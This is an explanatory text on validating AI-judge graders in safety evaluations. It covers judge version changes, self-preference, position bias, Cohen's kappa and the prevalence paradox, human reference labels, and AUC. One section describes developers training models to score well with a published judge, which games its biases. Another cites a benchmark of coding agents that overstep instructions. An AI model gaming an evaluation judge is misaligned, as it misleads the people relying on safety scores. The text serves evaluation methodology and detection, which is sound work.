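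Zhang and Yang also compared which proposals each judge put in its top 30%. The list changed by 59% between the two Mistral versions and by 39% between the two Gemma versions. Rerunning a single version also changes the list. After allowing for that, they attributed about 14 percentage points of the change to the new version for Mistral and 35 for Gemma. The Gemma update therefore changed the selection more, although Mistral's raw figure is higher.

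They suggest running the old and new judges on a small set of proposals of known quality, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge gives most proposals the same score, they advise against using it. If it changes the order of the proposals by more than a rerun would, the tester should mark everything again or keep the old judge. If it is only stricter or more lenient, the tester can adjust the scores. They set the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, so the cut-offs need more testing. In a test on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the method correctly detected a stricter judge. On the larger set of proposals, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark 33% of the time, and adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%.

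Yang and colleagues similarly found that using a larger judge does not always improve accuracy. They tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion reliably improved accuracy.

Some changes of judge affect results less. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a benchmark about self-harm, three judges marked the same responses, and the gap between their highest and lowest rates ranged from 0.5 to 7.8 points across 30 combinations of system and user profile. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Most scores on answerable questions fell, but the two judges' rankings of 11 models on the benchmark's calibrated accuracy measure had a correlation of 0.91.

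Rankings seem most stable when the models' harm rates are far apart. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harm rate under all 12 of Zhang's prompts, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places depending on the prompt. A claim that one model is far safer than another therefore depends less on the choice of judge than a claim that a model's harm rate is 22%.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared judges with human raters on questions in Indian languages. The average correlation on whether an answer's language was acceptable was 0.36 between two judges and between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. Averaging more judges moved the scores closer to the judges' shared view rather than to the human one. The gap was much smaller on a rubric with checkable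 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the same problem with safety judges, which were almost unanimous on several kinds of harmful request but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

### Self-preference and position bias

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give higher marks than deserved to its own answers or those of closely related models. A language model writes by choosing words that it rates as likely, so its own answers may score well because they look typical to it. Its training also rewarded a certain style and content, and it may reward the same things in the answers it judges. A model might also get a maths question wrong and then accept its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging. It would accept the same wrong answer from any model, so this last case can be mistaken for self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026)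 therefore checks claims of self-preference by swapping judges on maths, coding and general-knowledge questions.

Han and Kim measured preference by comparing each judge with the human voters, because a company's models may really be better. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own companies. Haiku, made by Anthropic, rated Anthropic's models lower than the voters did, and OpenAI's Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. So a shared developer does not reliably predict the direction of the bias, but readers need to know when a judge and a model share a developer so that they can check for bias.

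Such a bias is especially damaging in a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that two equally safe systems will generally get different scores if the judge makes errors at different rates on their outputs. The record should state whether the judge and the tested model are the same model, belong to the same family or come from the same company, and whether the developer used the judge in training.

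One precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the model it marks. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) did this when marking definitions in *KoAGE*, a benchmark of new Korean words, and checked the judge against a second judge and a human rater, who agreed with it 81% of the time. But if a comparison includes models from every major company, this rule requires more than one judge, and a difference between two models might then come from their judges. It is better to use one judge from a company with no model in the comparison, if a good enough one exists.

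Position bias affects judges that choose between two answers. Let *d* be how much better the judge rates answer X than answer Y on their content, and let *b* be a push towards whichever answer comes first. In a simplified model:

- with X first, the judge chooses X if *d* + *b* is above zero;
- with Y first, the judge chooses X if *d* − *b* is above zero.

If *d* is larger than *b* in magnitude, the same answer wins both times. If *b* is larger, the same position wins both times, regardless of content. Position bias should therefore matter most when two answers are close in quality. Consistent with this, most of the 16 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reversed their verdicts more often on a harder benchmark, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often.

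Position bias can be large. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in AI responses, ran eight judges with the answers in both orders. On average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent, meaning that the judge chose a different answer when the order changed or called a tie in only one order. The best judge was inconsistent 24.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges reduce position bias but don't remove it. A tester can run both orders and, as Han and Kim did, count a contradiction as a tie. The record should show whether she did this and how often the two orders disagreed.

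### Estimating judge and model effects together

If a model gets a low score, the model may be poor or the judge may be strict. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate both effects in one statistical model. They describe each mark as

*φ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁(judge) + *β*₂(model) + *β*₃(judge, model)

*φ* is an answer's position on a hidden continuous scale. The first term is the overall average, the second is how generous the judge is, and the third is how good the tested model is. The last term covers any effect specific to one judge marking one model, including self-preference. The method also estimates the points that divide the hidden scale into marks from 1 to 10, because the step from 3 to 4 may be smaller than the step from 8 to 9. It gives a range of plausible values for every effect.

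In an invented example using average marks, Judge A and Model A come from the same family, as do Judge B and Model B.

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 5 |
| Judge B | 5 | 5 |

Judge A is one point more generous than Judge B, with an average score of 6 against 5. Model A also averages one point more than Model B. But Judge A rates Model A two points above Model B, while Judge B rates them equally. The last term captures this two-point difference between the judges. Judge A may be favouring its relative, or Judge B may be failing to detect that Model A is better. Human marks on the same answers would help to decide which explanation is right.

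The calculation only works if the judges have marked some of the same models. If Judge A had marked only Model A and Judge B only Model B, the table would hold only two scores, 7 and 5, and nobody could tell whether the models or the judges caused the difference. Collections of published scores often have this problem, which is another reason to record the judge with every result and to keep the models' answers so that a second judge can mark them.

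The method can also show why judges disagree. In one of the paper's examples, an agreement statistic for human and automated judges was below zero but rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed the effect of each judge's general strictness. Most of the disagreement therefore came from some judges being consistently harsher than others. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to find such effects but not how large the effects are in real judges.

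### What a judge reports when there is nothing to find

Usami and colleagues use "dark current" to describe a judge's preference for one of two identical answers, when the only correct verdict is a tie. The term comes from engineering, where it refers to the small current a light sensor produces even in total darkness.

The main test used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public set of answers with labels for the better one. It ran two Qwen models, each with a neutral prompt and a strict one, and no combination of model and prompt preferred one of two identical answers. A judge that makes no such error in 102 tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 2.9%.

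A judge that called everything a tie would pass the test with identical answers, so the judges also had to compare answers that differed in quality. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 82% of calls. With the strict prompt, which had looked perfect on identical answers, it did so in only 59%, and its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204.

The test results also depend on the kind of input. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, but chose a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank text. A reader who saw only the pooled error rate of 67% could wrongly conclude that the judge invents preferences between ordinary answers. The 80 calls repeated just two prompts, so they are weaker evidence than calls on 80 different prompts would be.

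Comparing identical answers can also fail to reveal position bias. When the same Llama model compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers of equal quality, it chose the same position both times in 58 pairs. A good overall result can hide a weak area. In a test of 485 tasks, another judge passed both checks overall, but under the strict prompt it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 calls about following precise instructions.

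The equivalent test for a harm judge is to give it harmless replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a team whose judge flagged replies as successful attacks when they contained only an unknown-word or end-of-text marker. The team filtered these replies out. The hypothetical tester could add empty and garbled replies to her checks and report how many her judge flagged, separately from its errors on ordinary answers.

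### Archived judges and hosted judges

A tester can store an open-weight judge with its prompt, parser and serving software, and someone else can run it years later. Small numerical differences may still change a few verdicts, but nobody can withdraw the judge or update it unnoticed. A hosted judge lasts only as long as the provider offers it. Lushtaku and colleagues note that AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and its multilingual version all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has been retiring.

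Hosted judges are not always more capable than open-weight ones, although that is the usual argument for using them. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B matched human preferences as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash, the best hosted judge they tried, and cost $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts against $0.47. They tried only cheap hosted models, so the strongest ones might do better, especially on specialist questions such as whether chemistry instructions would work. Specialised training does not guarantee quality either, as Skywork-Critic-70B, an open model trained for judging, agreed with people less than any of the general-purpose models.

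A tester who needs a hosted judge can also run an archived one on the same answers and report both results. Chehbouni and colleagues ask people who use a proprietary judge whether they offer an open-source alternative. If the hosted judge disappears, later testers can still compare new models using the archived judge, and the answers that both judges scored show how far their verdicts differed.

### Training towards a published judge

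A serious objection to publishing all these details is that developers could train their models to satisfy the judge. A developer with the full judge could generate thousands of answers, keep the ones it passes and train on those. The harm rate would fall, but part of the improvement might come from phrasing that the judge tends to pass. Usami and colleagues cite attacks that got high approval rates from automated judges without correspondingly good answers.

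Zhang and Yang looked for a mild form of this by revising research proposals over six rounds with a judge's feedback. They found no clear gain over generic revision, and their data rule out a large one. This is only slightly reassuring, because six rounds of editing optimize far less strongly against a judge than training a model against it does.

Holding back some test items is common, and it stops a developer from training on the exact questions. It protects less against a model that has learned the judge's biases, because a judge that is too lenient on answers with a polite disclaimer will make the same mistake on new questions. To detect this, the tester can hold back a second judge or have people mark a fresh sample of answers. If the published judge's scores show a large fall in harm and the human marks don't, the model has probably learned the judge's biases.

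A tester can also identify the judge publicly without publishing its prompt. As with items too dangerous to publish, she can release a hash of the prompt, along with the model snapshot, the dates and the error rates, and show the prompt itself only to auditors, who can try it on their own answers. However, fewer people can then look for the judge's mistakes. Withholding the prompt may also protect less than it appears to, since judges tend to favour similar answers and a developer could train a system to score well with a similar public model.

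For most research benchmarks, full publication seems the better choice, because errors in the judge are common and outsiders can help find them. The case for restricted disclosure is stronger when a developer needs a low harm rate to release a product. In both cases, the tester should recheck the judge on answers from each newly trained model, since an old validation set contains no answers from a model that has since learned to score well with that judge.

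## Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to check a judge against people is percent agreement, the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. In the invented validation set, the judge and the people marked the same 34 answers harmful and the same 144 harmless, so they agreed on 178 of 200, or 89%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the answers were harmless. A program that passed every answer unread would agree with people on 160 of the 200, or 80%. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that allows for this. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

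*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Chance agreement here means the agreement of two raters who use each label as often as the real ones did but whose verdicts have nothing to do with each other. The judge marked 50 of the 200 answers harmful, a rate of 0.25, and people marked 40, a rate of 0.20. Unrelated verdicts at those rates would both be "harmful" for 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the answers and both "harmless" for 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so *P*ₑ is 0.65. Then

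*κ* = (0.89 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.24 / 0.35 = 0.69

The judge achieved 24 of the 35 points of agreement that were possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than unrelated verdicts would produce, and a negative value means worse. The program that passes everything has an observed agreement and a chance agreement of 0.80, so its kappa is 0.

A rough standard error for kappa is

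√(*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = √(0.89 × 0.11 / 200) / 0.35 = 0.063

A 95% interval for kappa extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.56 to 0.81. It is approximate because the formula treats *P*ₑ as known, although the tester estimated it from the same 200 answers. The interval is wide, even though the validation set took people some time to label.

### When harmful answers are rare

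Suppose the tester uses the same judge on a much safer model, which gives harmful answers only 2% of the time. The judge still flags 85% of harmful answers and passes 90% of harmless ones. With 1,000 labelled answers, she would expect these counts:

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 17 | 98 | 115 |
| Judge: harmless | 3 | 882 | 885 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

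The two agree on 899 answers, so percent agreement is 0.90, slightly higher than before. Chance agreement has risen to 0.115 × 0.02 + 0.885 × 0.98 = 0.87, which leaves room for at most 13 percentage points of agreement beyond chance. Kappa therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.23, even though the judge recognises each kind of answer exactly as well as before.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect, now called the prevalence paradox, in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). The paradox matters a great deal for safety tests because the behaviour testers look for is often rare.

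One proposed remedy is prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For two labels, it sets chance agreement to 0.5 whatever the raters' actual rates, which gives 2*P*ₒ − 1. The judge therefore gets 0.78 on the first set and 0.80 on the second. PABAK removes the paradox only because it is percent agreement on a different scale, so it has the same weakness as percent agreement. At a prevalence of 2%, the program that passes everything would have a PABAK of 0.96.

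The low kappa is also less paradoxical than the name suggests, because 98 of the judge's 115 flags are false alarms, compared with 16 of 50 in the first set. The judge would report a harm rate of 11.5% for a model whose true rate is 2%. A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct for this, but one who sees only the PABAK of 0.80 might not realise that a correction is needed.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second problem, which arises when the raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose people mark 60 of 100 answers harmful. Judge A flags 45 of those 60 and 25 of the other 40, while Judge B flags 25 of the 60 and 5 of the other 40. Each judge agrees with people on 60 of the 100 answers, but kappa is 0.13 for Judge A and 0.26 for Judge B. Judge B separates harmful from harmless answers better, but it would report a harm rate of 30%, which is further from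 people's 60% than the 70% Judge A would report. These harm rates can't be read from either percent agreement or kappa.

The table of four counts does, which is the main reason to publish it with the coefficient. Readers can also use it to calculate the judge's kappa at another prevalence, as above. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not hold if the safer model's harmful answers are subtler.

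The rarity of harmful answers is a bigger problem when the validation set is small. With 200 answers and a prevalence of 2%, about four would be harmful, and the formula above would give an interval for kappa from about −0.1 to 0.5. The tester could instead choose answers so that harmful ones are more common. This would give a better estimate of sensitivity, but kappa would apply to the chosen mixture, so she should record how she chose it.

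### Weighted kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa fits two raters who give unordered labels. If the labels are ordered, such as marks from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight *w* that grows with its size:

*κ*w = 1 − (Σ *w* × observed share) / (Σ *w* × share expected by chance)

The sums run over every possible pair of marks. With linear weights, a gap of two marks counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. The record should state the weights, because they can change the result noticeably. Kim and colleagues compared their judge of Korean word definitions with a human rater on a scale of wrong, partial and exact. For the same 150 judgments, the unweighted kappa was 0.72, the linearly weighted kappa was 0.79, and the kappa after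 reducing the scale to "exact or not" was 0.77.

Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. The raters can differ from item to item, but every item must have the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing ratings, and it has versions for unordered labels, ordered marks and numerical scores. It is the safer choice when, for example, twelve people have each labelled a different part of the set.

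When no marks are missing, the choice of agreement statistic may make little difference. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) collected 1,994 answers from question-answering systems and had three people mark each one 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Fleiss's kappa with quadratic weights and Krippendorff's alpha for ordered marks were both 0.79, and the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of people was 0.80.

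Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement across a whole group of raters, so they are good for reporting how far the people agreed among themselves but poor for reporting on the judge. If a tester puts one judge and three people into the same calculation, three of the six pairs contain no judge, and good agreement among the people can hide a bad judge. It is better to compare the judge with the people separately.

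A judge can correlate perfectly with people without ever agreeing with them, for example by always giving one mark less than they do. Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges and first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark. Of the 36 that passed, nine then failed a test based on kappa.

### Bands and cut-offs

In 1977 Richard Landis and Gary Koch gave names to ranges of kappa, and many papers still use them. Below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary.

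Such a name can reveal little about a judge. The invented judge's agreement is substantial on the first validation set and fair on the second, although its error rates did not change. Even on the first set alone, the interval for kappa, 0.56 to 0.81, covers every name from moderate to almost perfect.

The kappa a judge needs also depends on what the result is for, which a fixed cut-off can't reflect. A kappa of 0.6 might be enough to show that one model is far more harmful than another, if the judge makes similar errors on both. It would be much too low for a judge that decides by itself whether a reply to a suicidal user was safe. Missed harms and false alarms are not equally serious there, but kappa counts every disagreement equally. A tester who needs a pass mark should set it on sensitivity and specificity before seeing the data, and explain why errors at that rate would be tolerable.

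### Kappa in recent studies

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, has the clearest recent example of high agreement with low kappa. The researchers had three annotators label the logs of 200 agent runs on four yes-or-no questions, then compared three judges with the majority label. Each cell below gives percent agreement, then kappa.

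| Question | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5%; 0.85 | 85.0%; 0.08 | 85.0%; −0.01 |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0%; 0.37 | 68.5%; −0.12 | 70.5%; −0.03 |
| Did it change its environment needlessly? | 92.5%; −0.01 | 98.0%; −0.01 | 74.0%; −0.01 |
| Did it waste resources? | 93.5%; −0.02 | 98.0%; −0.01 | 48.0%; 0.01 |

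Averaged over the four questions, Gemini agreed with people 88.6% of the time and Claude 87.4%, so their percent agreement is similar. Their kappas differ clearly on the first question, where Claude's 85% agreement is barely better than chance.

Do and colleagues attribute the values near zero in the last two rows to the prevalence paradox, because needless changes and wasted resources are rare in most of their tasks. Rarity only partly explains these values. The invented judge still had a kappa of 0.23 at 2% prevalence, because it caught most of the harmful answers. If the percentages and kappas come from the same 200 runs, Gemini's figures for environment changes are possible only if either Gemini or the people flagged 14 runs, the other flagged one, and no run was flagged by both. Gemini flagged about 6% of runs in the main experiment, so it probably flagged the 14, and the people flagged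 none of those.

The validation set therefore contains no evidence that Gemini can recognise a needless change to the environment. Gemini was also the judge in the main experiment, where the rate of such changes, based on its verdicts, was 53% for one agent on one group of tasks. That figure may be right, but it would be much easier to believe if Gemini had been tested on runs in which people had already found violations.

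Kappa can also differ widely between criteria, which the overall figure doesn't show. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied chatbot replies to users who describe delusions or hallucinations. They wrote 16 messages based on published clinical cases, collected replies from four models, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion, for a total of 448 judgments. Two people answered every question and settled their disagreements by discussion. Against the agreed labels, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model, 0.56 for Kimi K2, and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three.

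Gemini's kappa was 1.00 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote's kappa was only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the delusion. The first question can be answered largely by looking for a sentence, while the second requires a view of what counts as embellishment. A reader mainly interested in embellished delusions could not rely on an overall kappa of 0.75. Each question also had only 64 judgments, drawn from 16 messages, so the figures for single questions are less certain than a reader might assume from the total of 448.

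Agreement also varies with the type of answer. In Kim and colleagues' sample of 150 judgments, the judge's kappa was 0.85 when models had defined a new Korean word without help and 0.57 when they had first seen it in a sentence. Percent agreement fell from 91% to 72%. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. Seeing the word in a sentence may help a model write a roughly correct definition, and those are the hardest to mark.

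Kim and colleagues had also tested candidate judges on 566 pairs of words and definitions with known verdicts, most of them deliberate mismatches. The kappas on these pairs were 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.77 for the same exact-or-not decision on real model answers. Almost any competent judge will score well on a validation set made of clear cases.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and compared the kappas from ten of them, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. One of these ten studies used Claude Opus 4.6 to validate medical concepts. Its kappa was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. From the first figure alone, the judge would have seemed fit for general use. In another study, a judge agreed with experts on 80% of cases but had a kappa of 0.59, because one rating was much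 more common than the others.

### What the reference labels are worth

All these figures depend on treating the human labels as correct. People disagree about harm, flattery and good advice, so a judge's kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree on the same answers.

*Judge's Verdict* makes this comparison systematically. Han and colleagues averaged each model's kappa with each of the three annotators. They then measured how far this was from the average kappa between pairs of annotators, in standard deviations of the human pairs' kappas. They called the 23 models within one standard deviation of the human average human-like, and the four models more than one standard deviation above it "super-consistent". Mixtral-8x22B had the highest kappa, 0.813.

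The standard deviation in this test comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators, so the boundary between the groups is fragile. The stated human baseline is 0.801, but the z-scores imply an average of about 0.78, since a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score close to zero. The annotators had trained on model answers and passed a pilot phase that required 80% accuracy, so they probably agreed more than untrained people would.

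A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose two people each give the right label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers, while a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 90%. Human agreement is therefore a useful comparison but not an upper limit. Han and colleagues point out that a judge that exceeds human agreement may also be oversimplifying, for example by applying one rule where people weigh several things.

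*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human annotators on each rule in a test of harmful social behaviour by chatbots, such as flattery or pretending to be human. In the first check, six people labelled 90 replies, with two annotators per reply. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and the annotators, and 0.76 between annotators. On the same 30 replies, the judge's kappa was 0.77 with one annotator but only 0.43 with the other.

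A second check used 180 other replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge's kappa was 0.65 and the human kappa was 0.73. The breakdown by rule is more informative than these overall figures, and five of the nine rules are shown below.

| The chatbot should not… | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| invent a personal life | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| imitate human speech habits | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| go along with doubtful claims | 0.57 | 0.42 |
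| flatter the user unprompted | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| prolong the conversation with hooks | 0.90 | 0.66 |

For doubtful claims, people agreed only moderately with each other, so the rule may need rewriting before anyone blames the judge. For flattery, people mostly agreed with each other but not with the judge, which points to a fault in the judge. These findings are tentative because there were only 20 replies per rule. The rough interval for the judge's kappa on flattery runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, and it would be wider if it accounted for each reply appearing twice in the comparison.

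The result also depends on how a tester combines several people's labels into one reference. Li and colleagues describe a study in which a judge's agreement was 0.83 when matching at least one expert counted as correct, but 0.51 against the majority of experts. Discussion and majority votes remove some individual mistakes, so a judge's kappa with a consensus label tends to be higher than its kappa with one person. Reese and colleagues compared their judges with a consensus, and their best judge's kappa of 0.75 was still below the 0.80 between the two raters before discussion. That 0.80 is at the edge of a band, and they call it "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another.

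Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators. The tester leaves out one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the others' labels. The tester repeats this for every annotator, and the comparison includes an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half or more of the annotators. Do and colleagues could have used this test because they had three labels per run. Huang and colleagues had only two per reply, which is too few.

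This standard is fairer than a fixed kappa because it adjusts to the task's difficulty. But it can be too easy to pass when the annotators are careless or confused. If they barely agree with each other, matching them means little, and the sensible response is to improve the instructions or find better annotators.

Some disagreement remains even among careful people, because an item can have more than one defensible label. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question so vaguely that the answer might help only an expert, and the rubric does not mention this case. If the form allows only one label, a person may choose "harmful" to be cautious, while the judge chooses "harmless" because the answer contains no instructions. They would count as disagreeing even if each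 would accept the other's label.

Testers can deal with this by asking annotators to tick every label they find defensible. In the invented validation set, the judge and the people disagreed on 22 answers. If people would have accepted either label for 10 of them, the judge made only 12 clear mistakes. But annotators who tick both labels whenever they are unsure will make almost any judge look accurate, so the record should include the share of items with more than one accepted label. If that share is large, the harm rate is uncertain however good the judge is, because it depends on how people settle the unclear cases.

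### Agreement among judges

Checking one judge against another avoids the expense of human labels, but judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In the correlations for acceptable language given earlier from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the figure was 0.36 between two judges or two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person.

If judges and people had the same underlying view and differed only by random noise, the correlation between a judge and a person should also have been about 0.36. Dividing 0.21 by 0.36, a standard correction for noise, gives a correlation of about 0.58 between the judges' shared view and the people's. This figure is rough because it uses averages over many pairs. It means the judges share something that people do not, perhaps because they learned from similar text and training. Agreement between two judges includes this shared part,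 so it can be high even when both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a more factual task, classifying how 300 new Korean words were formed. Two judges from different companies had a kappa of 0.85 with each other, but only 0.74 and 0.73 with a human rater. The underlying percentages imply that on at least 27 of the words, both judges gave the same answer and the human rater gave a different one. A tester who used the second judge to check the first would have counted all of these answers as confirmed.

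The same caution applies to rankings. Huang and colleagues marked all their models' replies again with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of the models hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.96). Yet GPT-5.4's kappa with people on the 180 replies was only 0.44. The stable ranking is good evidence that the order does not depend on which of the three judges they use. Checking whether people would produce the same order would require human labels for enough replies from each model.

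### Reliability and validity

Kappa between two people, two judges or two runs of one judge is evidence of consistency (reliability). Kappa between a judge and people is evidence that the judge's verdicts measure the right thing (validity), but only to the extent that the people's labels are valid.

The two raters in the psychosis study agreed well. Neither had clinical training, though clinicians helped write the criteria and gave them guidance. The kappa of 0.75 is therefore evidence that Gemini applies the seven criteria much as those two raters did, but weaker evidence that psychiatrists would call the same replies unsafe. Reese and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to use clinically trained raters.

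High agreement also doesn't show that the criteria are right. One of the seven penalizes replies that challenge or question the delusion, but Reese and colleagues also cite clinical guidelines that recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Both could be correct, since a therapist who knows the patient can do things that a chatbot should not. But if the criterion is wrong, a judge that follows it perfectly will give high marks to worse replies and still have an excellent kappa.

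Evidence on this has to come from outside the agreement study. Specialists can review the criteria, and a tester can check whether replies with bad marks lead to worse outcomes for users, although this check is slow and doing it directly may be unethical. For most benchmarks, a reader can expect at best a description of who wrote the rubric and who applied it.

### The agreement entry in a record

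Kim and colleagues provide a good model for reporting agreement. For each kind of judgment, they list the sample, its size, the percent agreement and kappa, and they describe which labels the judge tends to confuse. For yes-or-no verdicts, a tester should also report the four counts separately for each type of harm the evaluation covers.

The entry below extends the agreement line in the invented tester's record. All the new details are invented too.

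| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Same snapshot, prompt hash and threshold as in the evaluation |
| Validation set | 200 answers from Model M, drawn at random from its answers to 200 further risky prompts |
| Annotators | Two people with a day's training on the rubric; no chemistry or medical expertise |
| Labelling | Independent, without sight of the judge's verdicts; a third person decided the 16 disagreements |
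| Agreement between the two people | Both harmful 33; first only 9; second only 7; neither 151; agreement 0.92; kappa 0.75 |
| Agreement of the judge with the final labels | Both harmful 34; judge only 16; people only 6; neither 144; agreement 0.89 |
| Coefficient | Cohen's kappa, unweighted: 0.69; approximate 95% interval 0.56 to 0.81 |
| Unclear items | 14 answers for which at least one person accepted both labels |
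| Typical errors | Most false alarms were refusals that repeated the dangerous request |
| Not checked | Answers in languages other than English; answers from other models |

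## AUC and the choice of threshold

Percent agreement and kappa compare verdicts, but many judges first produce a score, which the tester then turns into a verdict. One example is Granite Guardian, a family of harm classifiers from IBM. When asked whether a message is harmful, the classifier begins its reply with "Yes" or "No". To compute the score, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (*Granite Guardian*, 2024) take the 20 most likely first tokens, add up the probabilities of those containing "yes" and of those containing "no", and divide the "yes" sum by the total of both sums. A prompted judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 also produces a score, but a coarser one.

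Such a judge can fail by ranking harmless answers above harmful ones, or it can rank them well but fail because its threshold is set in the wrong place. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, detects only the first failure.

### Building the ROC curve

Suppose a judge has scored seven answers. People marked three of them harmful, and the judge gave these 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The four harmless answers got 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To build the curve, we start with a threshold so high that the judge flags nothing, then lower it past one answer at a time. At each step, we record the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags (1 minus specificity).

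| Threshold | Newly flagged answer | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Harmful | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Harmful | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Harmless | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | Harmful | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | Harmless | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | Harmless | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | Harmless | 1 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each harmful answer moves the curve up by 1/3, and each harmless answer moves it right by 1/4.

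Every move to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is 1/4 wide and as tall as the sensitivity reached so far. For the harmless answer scored 0.7, the height is 2/3, because two of the three harmful answers have higher scores. For the other three harmless answers it is 1. The area is therefore

AUC = 1/4 × (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 11/12 = 0.92

Now count pairs instead. Three harmful and four harmless answers make 12 pairs, and the judge orders 11 of them correctly. The exception is the harmful answer scored 0.4 and the harmless one scored 0.7. The two calculations always match, because the height of each column is the share of harmful answers that outscore one particular harmless answer. Adding up the columns counts the correctly ordered pairs and divides by the number of pairs. If a harmful and a harmless answer have the same score, the curve moves diagonally and the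 pair contributes half:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (harmful answers × harmless answers)

A judge that scores at random gets an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the judge tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones, so reversing its scores would turn an AUC of 0.38 into 0.62. Medical researchers call the AUC the c statistic.

### What changes when every score is halved

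At a threshold of 0.5, the judge flags the answers scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its sensitivity is 2/3 and its specificity is 3/4. If an update to the judge halves every score, the order of the answers stays the same, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the judge flags nothing.

| | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation with the labels | 0.83 | 0.83 |
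| Sensitivity at 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
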